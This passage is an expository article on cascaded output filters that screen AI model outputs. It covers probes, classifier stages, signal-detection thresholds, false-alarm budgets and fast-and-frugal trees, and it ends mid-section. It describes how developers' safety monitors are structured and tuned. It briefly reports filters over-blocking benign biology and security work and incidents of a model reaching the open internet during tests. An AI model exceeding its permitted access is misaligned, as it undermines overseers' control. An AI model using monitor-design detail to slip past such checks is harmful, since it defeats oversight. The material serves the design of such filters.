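# Cheap sequential filters for screening AI outputs when misses and false alarms cost different amounts

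## What an output filter does and how its errors are counted

An output filter is a program that checks the text an AI model writes and determines whether it reaches the user. Companies that offer large language models use these filters because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not work reliably. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training and produce, for example, working instructions for a cyberattack. The filter is usually a classifier, a second model that gives text a higher score the more harmful it looks. The developer sets a threshold, and the filter flags any text that scores above it.

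Every output filter lets some harmful outputs through and flags some harmless ones, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other. The two mistakes are rarely equally bad. Several developers now use a cascade, in which a cheap filter scores every output and a more expensive one receives only those the first sends on.

### From the model to the user

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* the system that their employer, Anthropic, built to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a user asks about toxins, for example, the first check runs while the model is still writing its answer. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers inside the network. A linear probe, which Anthropic trained to detect harmful output, scores each token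 with a weighted sum of its activations, and the system keeps a running average of the scores. The text streams to the user while the average stays below a threshold. If the average rises above it, the system escalates, sending the question and answer to a second classifier, which is a small language model. The system then uses a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) to decide whether to let the answer continue or refuse.

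In a trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of a month's production traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05%. That is roughly 110 escalations for every refusal, so the second check let through nearly everything the probe escalated.

When a system streams its output, the filter scores the answer again as new tokens arrive. It can pass the text so far and still block the answer later, but once it blocks, the user sees nothing further. A harmless answer therefore has to pass every check to be shown in full, and part of a harmful answer may already be on the user's screen when the filter blocks it.

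The first stage can also stop a text by itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe at Google DeepMind with two thresholds. A score at or below the lower threshold releases the text, a score at or above the upper one flags it, and a language model classifies only the texts that score in between. The probe screened users' prompts rather than the model's outputs, but the same layout applies to outputs. A point where a stage ends the screening is called a pass exit if the stage releases the output and a block exit if it stops the output.

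Google DeepMind's probe has both exits, while Anthropic's has only a pass exit. The monitor described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also has only a pass exit. Its fast classifier checks only whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides what kind of threat, if any, the response poses and whether the user may see it. SC Media, a trade publication, reported a similar layout for the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in which a screen of the activations comes first and a classifier makes the final decision.

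### What can follow a flag

When the last stage upholds a flag, the developer chooses how to respond. The simplest response is to refuse outright. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company does this when a request looks like an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. A request for exploit code may instead go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in the same conversation with a notice that the model has changed. Opus 4.8 has its own filters and may also block the request.

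OpenAI has changed its response to suspicious use more than once. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it moved suspicious users to a weaker model. With GPT-5.4, it stopped doing this for cybersecurity and began blocking individual messages on some of its services. A human might also review accounts that collected too many flags. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI brought weaker models back as an option for users who want to retry a prompt (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

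For agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, a filter may have to stop an action rather than a text. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause the task. In ChatGPT, the company may then ask the user to review the action, while a task run through the API just stops.

The choice of response determines how much harm a mistake does. A programmer whose harmless question goes to Opus 4.8 gets a somewhat weaker answer, whereas a company whose overnight job stops may lose the night's work. A mistake can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before any output appears, in the categories where it says its false positives are rarest, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

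### Four outcomes, two rates

A harmful output that the filter flags is a hit, and a harmful output that it lets through is a miss. A harmless output that it flags is a false alarm, and a harmless output that it lets through is a correct pass. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of harmful outputs. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless outputs. Machine-learning papers usually call these the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Neither rate measures the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are harmful before any screening. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, and it depends on both rates and the base rate.

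In a cascade, one can count these errors for each stage or for the whole system. The difference is large for false alarms, because when the cheap stage wrongly escalates an output, the developer pays for a second check but the user may notice nothing. Only a final false alarm, one that the whole system acts on, does the user much harm. When the cheap stage misses a bad output and releases it, the output never reaches the expensive stage, so that stage cannot correct the miss, however accurate it is.

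Counting errors also requires a line between harmful and harmless content, so published figures need careful reading. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the filter's intended scope. Professional virology is inside the scope because the same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon. If the filter flags a vaccine researcher's virology request and sends it to a weaker model, Anthropic therefore doesn't count a false positive, even if answering the request would have harmed nobody. Under the definitions above, that flag would be a false alarm. For cybersecurity, Anthropic also describes a "safety margin" of benign requests that it blocks out of caution, though it would prefer to allow them. A developer's false-positive rate can thus be lower than the rate at which the filter affects harmless users.

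### Why rarity dominates

In a hypothetical service, the model produces one harmful output in 10,000, and the filter has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million outputs would divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 hits | 5 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 false alarms | 989,901 correct passes | 999,900 |

The filter raises about 105 false alarms for each hit, and its precision is 0.94%. With *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general relation is

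hits ÷ false alarms = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [*h* ÷ *f*].

The odds that a flagged output is harmful are the filter's quality, *h* ÷ *f*, multiplied by the odds that any output is harmful. Here *h* ÷ *f* is 95, but harmful outputs are so rare, at odds of 1 ÷ 9,999, that precision is still low. A perfect hit rate would add five hits per million outputs and leave precision just under 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate does far more. Precision rises to about 9% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and to about 49% at 0.01%. The original filter would also reach 49% on a service where one output in 100 was harmful.

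One in 10,000 is a realistic figure for at least some kinds of harm. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and graded the results automatically. It estimated that, before any filtering, about 8.6 replies in every 100,000 would violate its harassment policy and about 70 would contain disallowed sexual content. OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. If the grader wrongly flagged only 5 harmless replies in every 100,000 for harassment, those errors would make up more than half of the 8.6.

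Whether a filter with a precision below 1% is useful depends on the costs of its errors. Suppose that in the invented service a miss costs 1,000 units and a final false alarm costs 1. With no filter, the 100 harmful outputs cost 100,000 units. If the service blocks whatever the filter flags, the five misses cost 5,000 units and the false alarms 9,999, or about 15,000 in total. The filter therefore cuts the total cost by 85%, even though 99 out of 100 flags are wrong. If both errors cost 1 unit, the same filter would raise the total cost from 100 units to about 10,000. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is an even worse guide than precision, because a filter that never flags anything scores 99.99% on this service, while the one in the table scores 99.0%.

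### Why the best classifier does not check everything

A better classifier would reduce both errors, but running the best one available on every output is expensive. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking all traffic with a language model about as capable as the one it guards could double the cost of the service. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that both limited its use. A probe adds almost no computing cost because it reads activations that the guarded model computes anyway. If an expensive classifier receives only 5.5% of the traffic, running it costs roughly an eighteenth of what it would cost to run it on all traffic.

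Delay is another reason, because a check that has to finish before any text appears adds its running time to every reply. OpenAI's message blocks for GPT-5.4 are asynchronous, meaning that the answer does not wait for the check, so text can reach the user before the check finishes.

Developers sometimes pay for full coverage when they are worried enough about misses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors all of the model's tool-using work for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost".

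The same trade-off applies to searches through old records. When Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during tests, it first scanned the transcripts for signs such as public network addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That yield would be unacceptably low for a filter that blocks people, but it was acceptable here because the scan only selected transcripts for a second reading.

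### Who bears which error

When the filter's final decision is a false alarm, the user gets a refusal or a weaker answer and can at least complain. A miss mostly harms people outside the conversation who had no say in where the threshold was set, such as the owner of a server that someone then breaks into.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology queries. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but it accepted these false alarms because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter. In its own tests, this change cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%.

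Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by a weighted sum of error rates in which false alarms on ordinary, unrelated traffic carried the most weight. This is compatible with treating a single miss as much worse than a single false alarm, because the weights apply to rates rather than to individual errors. Where harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, a percentage point on the false-alarm rate affects about 10,000 times as many outputs as a percentage point on the miss rate.

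False alarms can also harm third parties, not just users. Harmful requests in cybersecurity look much like defensive ones, so a filter may stop an engineer who is repairing the flaw that an attacker wants to exploit. OpenAI concedes that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop defensive work, and Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier for Fable 5 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

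### What the designer has to choose

The developer of a cascade must decide how strict to make the low-compute first stage, and whether it may release outputs, block them, or both. A low threshold uses more computing because it sends more harmless outputs to the second stage, while a high threshold releases more harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues could set their first threshold low because a flag there leads to escalation rather than refusal. If the first stage could also block outputs, fewer would need a second check, but its false alarms would be final.

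Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to study how observers pick out faint signals from noise. Applied to a filter, the theory separates the threshold from sensitivity, or d′, which is the distance between the filter's average scores for harmful and harmless outputs, measured in standard deviations. It also gives a way to calculate the best threshold from the base rate of harmful outputs and how serious misses and false alarms are.

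Psychologists have studied exits in fast-and-frugal trees, which are decision sequences that check one cue at a time. Each cue has one exit, except the last, which has two. The direction of the early exits makes the whole sequence more prone to misses or to false alarms, even when the cues stay the same.

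## Setting one threshold when the two errors cost different amounts

When a service relies on a cheap filter alone, it blocks whatever the filter flags and releases everything else. The developer only has to choose the score at which the filter flags an output. A mistaken flag does far less harm if it triggers a second check instead of a refusal, so that case calls for a different threshold.

### Sensitivity and bias

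Signal detection theory treats the scores of harmful and harmless outputs as two overlapping distributions. Harmful outputs score higher on average, but some harmless ones, such as a safety leaflet that names a dozen poisons, score higher than some harmful ones. In the textbook case, both distributions are normal (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. If we measure scores in standard deviations from the harmless average, the harmful average is d′. The hit rate is the share of harmful outputs that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that do.

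Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with d′ = 2. With the threshold at 0.5, the hit rate is 93.3% and the false-alarm rate 30.9%. To get back from these rates to d′, one converts them into z scores, where z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. Here z(0.933) is 1.5 and z(0.309) is −0.5, so

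d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.

The same two numbers give the bias, *c*:

*c* = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5.

Bias, written *c*, is the distance from the neutral point to the threshold. The neutral point lies halfway between the two averages, where the curves cross. A negative *c* means the threshold is liberal, and a positive *c* means it is conservative.

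A hit rate depends on both a filter's sensitivity and its threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that part of the disagreement came from different thresholds. The remedy was to have radiologists examine every image with a liberal threshold, then re-examine the positives with a conservative one. Someone comparing output filters can also mistake a difference in threshold for a difference in sensitivity. A filter with a hit rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 15.9% looks quite different from the one above, but its d′ is also 2, and moving the threshold by half a standard deviation turns one into the other. A filter with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% is better than both, with a d′ of about 4.

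The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. For d′ = 2, the curve in Kaivanto and Steel's *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (2019) has hit rates of 31%, 84% and 99% at false-alarm rates of 1%, 16% and 69%. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 16% adds 53 percentage points to the hit rate, but raising it from 16% to 69% adds only 15. The area under this curve is 0.92, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This area is fairly high, but it turns out to be of little use when harm is rare.

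Measuring d′ can run into two problems. First, the two standard deviations may differ, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption that they are equal as particularly suspect. A developer can easily test it on a filter that outputs scores by plotting the z score of the hit rate against that of the false-alarm rate at several thresholds. The slope of the line is the harmless standard deviation divided by the harmful one, so it should be close to 1. Second, a small test set can make d′ infinite, as happens when a filter catches all 50 harmful examples and its hit rate is 100%. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of harmful examples, which here gives a hit rate of 99.0%, and to correct the false-alarm rate in the same way.

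### Deriving the best threshold

Consider only the outputs that get one particular score. Some are harmful and some harmless, in proportion to the heights of the two curves at that score and to the base rate *b*. If the filter flags them all, the service pays for the harmless ones. If it passes them all, the service pays for the harmful ones. Flagging is cheaper when

cost of a miss × *b* × harmful height > cost of a false alarm × (1 − *b*) × harmless height.

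Dividing through gives a rule for the ratio of the two heights, called the likelihood ratio. The filter should flag when the harmful height divided by the harmless height exceeds

β = (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × [(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*].

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. β is the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point, whatever the shape of the two score distributions, as long as the curve gets steadily flatter.

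Each cost in the formula is the cost of the error minus what the right decision would have cost. Kaivanto and Steel give an example from lead poisoning, with figures from a 1991 medical study. A missed case cost $6,159, but a detected case still cost $4,361 because of treatment and lasting damage, so the miss itself added only $1,798. A false alarm added $105. The ratio is therefore about 17 to 1, whereas using the gross costs would have given about 37 to 1. The same correction applies to a filter when a determined user gets the blocked information elsewhere. If blocking prevents only half of the harm, only that half counts as the cost of a miss.

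For equal normal curves, β translates directly into a position. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is zero at the neutral point and grows by d′ with every standard deviation above it, so the best bias is

*c* = ln β ÷ d′.

### Rare harm calls for a strict threshold

The invented service has one harmful output in 10,000. A miss costs it 1,000 units and a false alarm costs 1 unit. Suppose it uses a cheap filter with d′ = 2. Then β is 9,999 ÷ 1,000, or about 10, and *c* is 2.30 ÷ 2, or 1.15. The threshold should be 2.15 standard deviations above the harmless average, well on the conservative side of neutral. The table gives the expected costs per 10,000 outputs at this and other thresholds.

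| Threshold | Likelihood ratio there | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.45 | 0.001 | over 99.99% | 99.3% | 0 | 9,928 | 9,928 |
| 1.00 (neutral) | 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 159 | 1,586 | 1,745 |
| 2.15 (best) | 10 | 44.0% | 1.6% | 560 | 157 | 717 |
| 3.09 | 65 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 862 | 10 | 872 |
| No filter | – | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

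A developer who considers only that misses are 1,000 times worse, and forgets the base rate, ends up with the filter in the top row, which blocks nearly everything and costs almost ten times as much as having no filter. The neutral threshold also costs 75% more than having no filter. Worse misses justify a liberal threshold only if the cost ratio is larger than the odds against harm. Here the cost ratio is 1,000 and the odds are 9,999 to 1.

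This threshold is strict because it requires strong evidence, even though the service blocks outputs that are almost certainly harmless. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a filter's scores are well-calibrated probabilities, the best threshold on the probability depends only on the costs. With these costs, the service should block any output with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful. But an average output starts at 1 in 10,000, so the evidence has to raise its odds tenfold before blocking is the better choice. A filter with d′ = 2 produces evidence that strong for only 44% of harmful outputs.

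According to Swets and colleagues, thresholds used in practice have slopes between about 5 and 1/5, so a slope of 10 is stricter than most diagnostic work requires. Kaivanto and Steel show the same pattern in testing for tuberculosis, where a 1971 study estimated that a miss costs 400 times as much as a false alarm. They assume a test with d′ = 1 and keep the costs fixed. At a US prevalence of 0.05%, the best threshold flags 1.6% of healthy people and catches 13.6% of the sick. At the 0.87% prevalence of Lusaka province in Zambia, the best threshold flags 78% of healthy people and catches 96% of the sick.

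Kaivanto and Steel conclude from such cases that the base rate affects the threshold much more than the costs do. Part of their reason is that a rise in the base rate changes both sides of the odds, increasing the harmful share and reducing the harmless share. This hardly matters when harm is rare, since going from 1 to 2 in 10,000 doubles the harmful share but barely changes the harmless share. Multiplying either the base rate or the cost of a miss by ten then moves the threshold by the same amount, 1.15 standard deviations when d′ is 2. The base rate has more influence mainly because it can differ so much between groups. Kaivanto and Steel cite prisons in Rio de Janeiro state where tuberculosis was 15 times as common as in the general population, and argue that applying the general threshold there amounts to valuing prisoners' lives less. By the same arithmetic, if one part of the service's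 traffic contained one harmful output in 1,000, the neutral threshold would be right for that part and badly wrong for the rest.

Even at the best threshold, the filter misses 56% of harmful outputs, and only a higher d′ would lower the total cost further. With the same costs and base rate, the lowest achievable total is about 990 for d′ = 1, 717 for d′ = 2, 349 for d′ = 3 and 127 for d′ = 4. The false-alarm rate at the best threshold rises from 0.25% at d′ = 1 to 1.6% at d′ = 2, then falls to 1.2% at d′ = 3 and 0.5% at d′ = 4. A very weak filter should rarely flag anything because its flags are weak evidence of harm, while a somewhat better one catches enough additional harmful outputs to justify more false alarms. An increase in false alarms after a developer upgrades a poor filter is therefore not necessarily a sign of a mistake.

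### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

Many developers would rather not put a number on how bad a miss is. They can instead set a limit on false alarms and catch as many harmful outputs as that limit allows. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) traces to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's 1928 and 1933 papers on hypothesis testing, where the limit on wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis is by convention 5%. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to classifiers. According to the lemma, the best rule for any given limit is to flag the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios until the false-alarm limit is reached. The cost-based approach also uses a likelihood-ratio cut-off, so the two differ only in how they choose it.

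A budget is easy to monitor and to explain to the people affected by refusals. When harm is rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the developer can closely estimate the false-alarm rate from the share of traffic that the filter flags, without labelling anything.

A threshold that only just meets a false-alarm limit on sample data has about an even chance of exceeding it on new data, because the sample rate is as likely to be too low as too high and the threshold leaves no margin for error. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated a filter with d′ = 2 and a limit of 5%. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, and in each one picked the lowest threshold that kept the sample's false-alarm rate within 5%. The true rate exceeded the limit in about half of the data sets. Cross-validation,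 which averages the rate over several slices of the data, did no better.

Their remedy is to set aside harmless cases not used to train the filter, rank them by score, and choose a threshold high enough that the true false-alarm rate has at most, say, a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. For a limit of 0.1%, their formula requires at least 2,995 harmless outputs, and with so few the threshold has to be the highest score among them. With 100,000 outputs, the developer could let about 83 score above the threshold, instead of the 100 that would match the 0.1% limit exactly. Harmless outputs are plentiful, so developers can easily collect enough to keep this margin small. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, lists two drawbacks of cost-based methods: they lack such a guarantee, and they require knowing what each error costs.

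A false-alarm budget still implies a cost for a miss. Kaivanto and Steel find that cost by running the formula for β backwards. They use a threshold's likelihood ratio and the base rate to calculate the cost of a miss at which that threshold would be the best one. A budget of 0.1% puts the threshold of the invented service's filter at 3.09, where the likelihood ratio is about 65. Dividing 9,999 by 65 gives about 153, so a developer who adopts this budget acts as if a miss were 153 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss in fact costs 1,000 units, the budget raises the total cost from 717, at the best threshold, to 872. A 1% budget implies that a miss is about 705 times as bad as a false alarm, and the conventional 5% implies about 2,750 times.

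Kaivanto and Steel note that the implied values are those that would justify a threshold, which may have nothing to do with why someone chose it. But the values show how a false-alarm budget that was sensible when the developer set it can become too strict during a wave of attacks or after a filter upgrade. If the base rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and the budget stays at 0.1%, the implied harm of a miss falls from 153 times that of a false alarm to 15 times, although the actual harm is the same. Improving the filter to d′ = 3 at the original base rate also lowers the ratio, from 153 to about 85.

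The same approach can limit misses instead. Tong and colleagues use "type I error" for whichever mistake matters more, which in their cancer example is missing a patient who has the disease. A developer might likewise require the filter to catch 90% of harmful outputs. With d′ = 2, this would mean a false-alarm rate of 24% and a total cost of about 2,460 units, more than twice the cost of using no filter. The 90% target would minimize total cost only if a miss cost about 17,600 units.

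Holding one error rate at a set level can leave the other very high. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates this with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The paper lets the classifier leave some cases undecided so that it can keep both error rates low on the rest. A cascade does something similar when its first stage escalates an output instead of making a decision.

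### Whether anyone can state the costs

One objection is that the cost of a miss is a made-up number. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) observes that medical decision makers are often unable or reluctant to state how they weigh benefits against harms, and sometimes don't know. Assigning a cost is harder for output filters, since a missed output might be an insult or a working step towards a weapon.

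Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, make a broader version of the objection. They class signal detection theory as a theory for "small worlds", the statistician Leonard Savage's term for situations in which the decision maker knows every possible outcome and its probability. Most real decisions happen in large worlds, where probabilities drift and surprises occur. An output filter works in a large world because attackers change their methods once they find out what it blocks. This changes both the base rate of harmful outputs and the scores they receive, so even a precisely calculated threshold can become outdated within a month.

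Swets and colleagues point out that someone who can't estimate the separate costs and benefits can use their ratio instead. It is easier to judge how many refused students or programmers would be as bad as one released exploit than to put a dollar value on either. When harm is rare, the ratio affects the threshold only through its product with the base rate. In the invented service, the average unfiltered output carries 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.1 units, of expected harm, and blocking a harmless output does 1 unit of harm. The evidence therefore has to be about ten times as likely if the output is harmful as if it is harmless. A service with a tenth of the base rate and ten times the harm per miss would need the same threshold.

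People in medicine can produce such ratios but seldom do. The tuberculosis figure came from asking physicians to weigh correct and mistaken diagnoses, including the effects on their own reputations. The lead-poisoning figures came from adding up medical bills and lost earnings. But Kaivanto and Steel describe a survey of the medical literature from 1976 to 1997 that found only 48 articles that mentioned such a ratio or an explicit method for choosing the threshold, and only 14 that used a ratio in analysing an ROC curve.

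An evaluation that doesn't state the costs of the two errors still depends on an assumption about them. Accuracy, for example, treats misses and false alarms as equally costly, which almost nobody who screens for dangerous outputs believes. Flores and colleagues had a language model sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences by the measures they used to evaluate classifiers. At two of the three conferences, more than half of the papers relied on accuracy.

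Reporting results over a range of cost ratios is a more honest way to handle the uncertainty. Cost curves do this by plotting a classifier's expected cost against a quantity that combines the base rate and the two error costs. As *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains, each threshold appears as a straight line, and the lowest line at any point on the horizontal axis belongs to the best threshold for those conditions. *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, a comment by one of the method's two inventors, argues that one can therefore compare classifiers without knowing the costs or the base rate. This is true when one classifier's line lies below the other's everywhere, but if the lines cross, someone still has to judge which side of the crossing the service is on.

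Flores and colleagues recommend limiting the range to ratios that somebody could defend. They derive scores that average only over a chosen interval, in response to medical statisticians' complaint that averaging over all possible ratios gives weight to some that no clinician would accept. For the invented service, a defensible interval might run from 100 to 10,000. The table shows the total cost per 10,000 outputs for three thresholds, each the best for one assumed cost of a miss.

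| Threshold set for a miss cost of | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Total if a miss costs 100 | Total if a miss costs 1,000 | Total if a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6% | 0.05% | 95 | 908 | 9,041 |
| 1,000 | 44.0% | 1.6% | 213 | 717 | 5,758 |
| 10,000 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 1,602 | 1,745 | 3,173 |
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If a miss costs only 100 units, this filter is hardly worth having, since even the best threshold saves just 5%. If a miss costs 10,000 units, the neutral threshold is best and saves 68%. The threshold set for 1,000 is the safest compromise in relative terms, because it never costs more than about 2.2 times the best available, while the one set for 10,000 can cost 17 times the best available. In absolute terms, the threshold set for 10,000 is safer, because its largest avoidable loss is about 1,500 units, compared with about 2,600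 for the one set for 1,000. A developer who mainly fears the worst case would therefore choose the threshold set for 10,000, which is the more liberal setting.

A developer can also use the table to decide whether a filter is better than none without knowing exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a given threshold, the filter is better if the number of false alarms as bad as one miss exceeds the odds against harm multiplied by the false-alarm rate and divided by the hit rate. This break-even number is about 50 for the threshold set for 100, about 360 for the one set for 1,000, and about 1,890 for the one set for 10,000. A developer who can't say whether a harmful output is 1,000 or 5,000 times as bad as a needless refusal may still be sure that it is more than 360 times as bad.

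## How the exits of a fast-and-frugal tree set its bias

When a developer runs several filters in sequence, the bias of the screening depends on the exits as well as the thresholds. Psychologists worked out how exits affect bias while studying fast-and-frugal trees, which people such as paramedics can follow without a calculator.

A fast-and-frugal tree checks a fixed list of cues, one at a time. A cue is a piece of evidence with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a symptom is present or whether a filter's score is above its threshold. At every cue except the last, one answer leads to a decision, called an exit, and the other leads to the next cue. At the last cue, both answers lead to exits, so a tree with *m* cues has *m* + 1 exits. With five cues, that makes 6 exits. A full decision tree would have 32, one for every combination of answers.

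OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.4 is a fast-and-frugal tree whose two cues are a topic classifier and a reasoning model. Google DeepMind's probe is not one, because its first stage has two exits as well as a route to the next stage. Anthropic's cascade has the right exits, but its last decision uses a weighted sum of both scores, so a low score from the probe can offset a high one from the classifier. In a fast-and-frugal tree, later cues cannot override an exit, and it doesn't matter how narrowly an output got past an earlier cue.

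### A tree for chest pain

In 1997, Green and Mehr published a tree for emergency physicians deciding whether to send patients with severe chest pain to the coronary care unit or to a regular bed. The physician first checks the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical trace. If it has changed, the patient goes to the coronary care unit. If not, the physician asks whether chest pain is the chief complaint, and if it isn't, the patient gets a regular bed. The remaining patients go to the coronary care unit if they have any of several other warning signs, and otherwise to a regular bed.

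*Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* (Martignon, Erickson and Viale, 2022) rebuilds the tree from the records of 89 patients, 15 of whom had heart attacks. Using the ST segment alone admits 33 patients to the unit and misses two heart attacks. Also admitting everyone with chest pain catches all 15 but raises admissions to 60. Adding the third cue reduces admissions to 50 and still catches all 15, so the finished tree has 35 false alarms among the 74 patients who had no heart attack.

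Luan and colleagues report that the tree was more accurate overall than a logistic regression that used eight cues at once. But 15 heart attacks is a small sample, and even a tree with a true hit rate of 82% would catch all 15 about one time in 20.

### Four ways to point the exits

With the same three cues in the same order, the exits at the first two can each point either way, which gives four possible trees. Luan and colleagues name each tree by those two exits, using *s* for signal and *n* for noise. In an output filter, an *s* exit blocks the output and an *n* exit passes it. The coronary tree is an *sn* tree because its first exit leads to the unit and its second to a regular bed.

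F₁ is the event that the first cue flags a case, and F₂ and F₃ are the same for the second and third cues. Each tree flags the following cases.

| Tree | Flags a case if | Share of cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ss | any cue flags it | P(F₁) + P(not F₁, F₂) + P(not F₁, not F₂, F₃) |
| sn | the first cue flags it, or both others do | P(F₁) + P(not F₁, F₂, F₃) |
| ns | the first cue and at least one other flag it | P(F₁, F₂) + P(F₁, not F₂, F₃) |
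| nn | all three cues flag it | P(F₁, F₂, F₃) |

Applied to harmful outputs, these formulas give the hit rate. Applied to harmless outputs, they give the false-alarm rate.

For the 89 coronary patients, the bias *c* was 0.37 for the nn tree, −0.31 for ns, −0.88 for sn and −1.47 for ss. Negative values indicate a liberal bias, so the tendency to admit patients increases steadily from nn to ss, although each cue means the same thing in all four trees.

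A more liberal tree is not always worth its extra false alarms. The ss and sn trees both catch all 15 heart attacks, but the ss tree admits about 64 of the 74 other patients, as implied by the bias and sensitivity that Luan and colleagues give for it, while the sn tree admits 35. On this sample, the ss tree is therefore the worse choice at any ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost. A larger sample might justify the ss tree if it included a heart attack that the sn tree missed.

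### Why the first differing exit decides

The four coronary trees illustrate a general property that Luan and colleagues call lexicographic decision bias. When two trees have the same cues in the same order and with the same thresholds, the tree with the *s* exit at the first cue where their exits differ is at least as liberal as the other, whatever exits come later.

Their proof starts from the fact that both trees treat every case identically up to the differing cue, so the same cases reach it. The tree with the *s* exit immediately flags every case that this cue flags. The tree with the *n* exit releases every case that the cue doesn't flag, so it can later flag only cases that the first tree has already flagged. The argument applies separately to harmful and harmless cases, so neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate of the *s* tree can be lower than those of the *n* tree. It requires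 no assumption about the distribution of scores, the correlation between cues or the base rate.

A longer tree can select fewer people than another tree with the same cues, even if more of its exits lead to selection. START, a triage procedure that New York paramedics used on September 11, 2001, has five cues and the exits nsss. Paramedics first check whether an injured person can walk, and anyone who can has to wait. Among the others, they immediately treat anyone who isn't breathing, breathes too fast, has poor circulation or can't follow simple commands. Four of the six exits lead to immediate treatment, yet START never selects anyone who can walk. An snnn tree with the same cues would select everyone who can't walk, which includes everyone START selects, plus any walker who showed all four of the other signs.

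The size of the difference depends on the filters. With five independent filters, each with a hit rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 15.9%, an snnn tree has a hit rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 15.9%, while an nsss tree has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 7.9%. Later filters cannot lower the snnn tree's false-alarm rate below that of the first filter, or raise the nsss tree's hit rate above that of the first filter.

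Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017) note in *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* that a fast-and-frugal tree gives the same output as a weighted sum in which each weight exceeds all the later ones combined. With three cues, the weights could be 4, 2 and 1 points. The nn tree then flags cases with 7 points, ns those with at least 5, sn those with at least 3 and ss those with at least 1. Reversing an exit therefore moves the threshold for flagging a case. The only difference between the tree and the sum is that the tree usually stops before checking every cue.

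Choosing a tree's exits gives coarser control over its bias than setting a threshold on a continuous score. If the order of the cues is fixed, a tree with three cues has four possible exit settings, and a tree with five has 16.

### What makes a tree accurate

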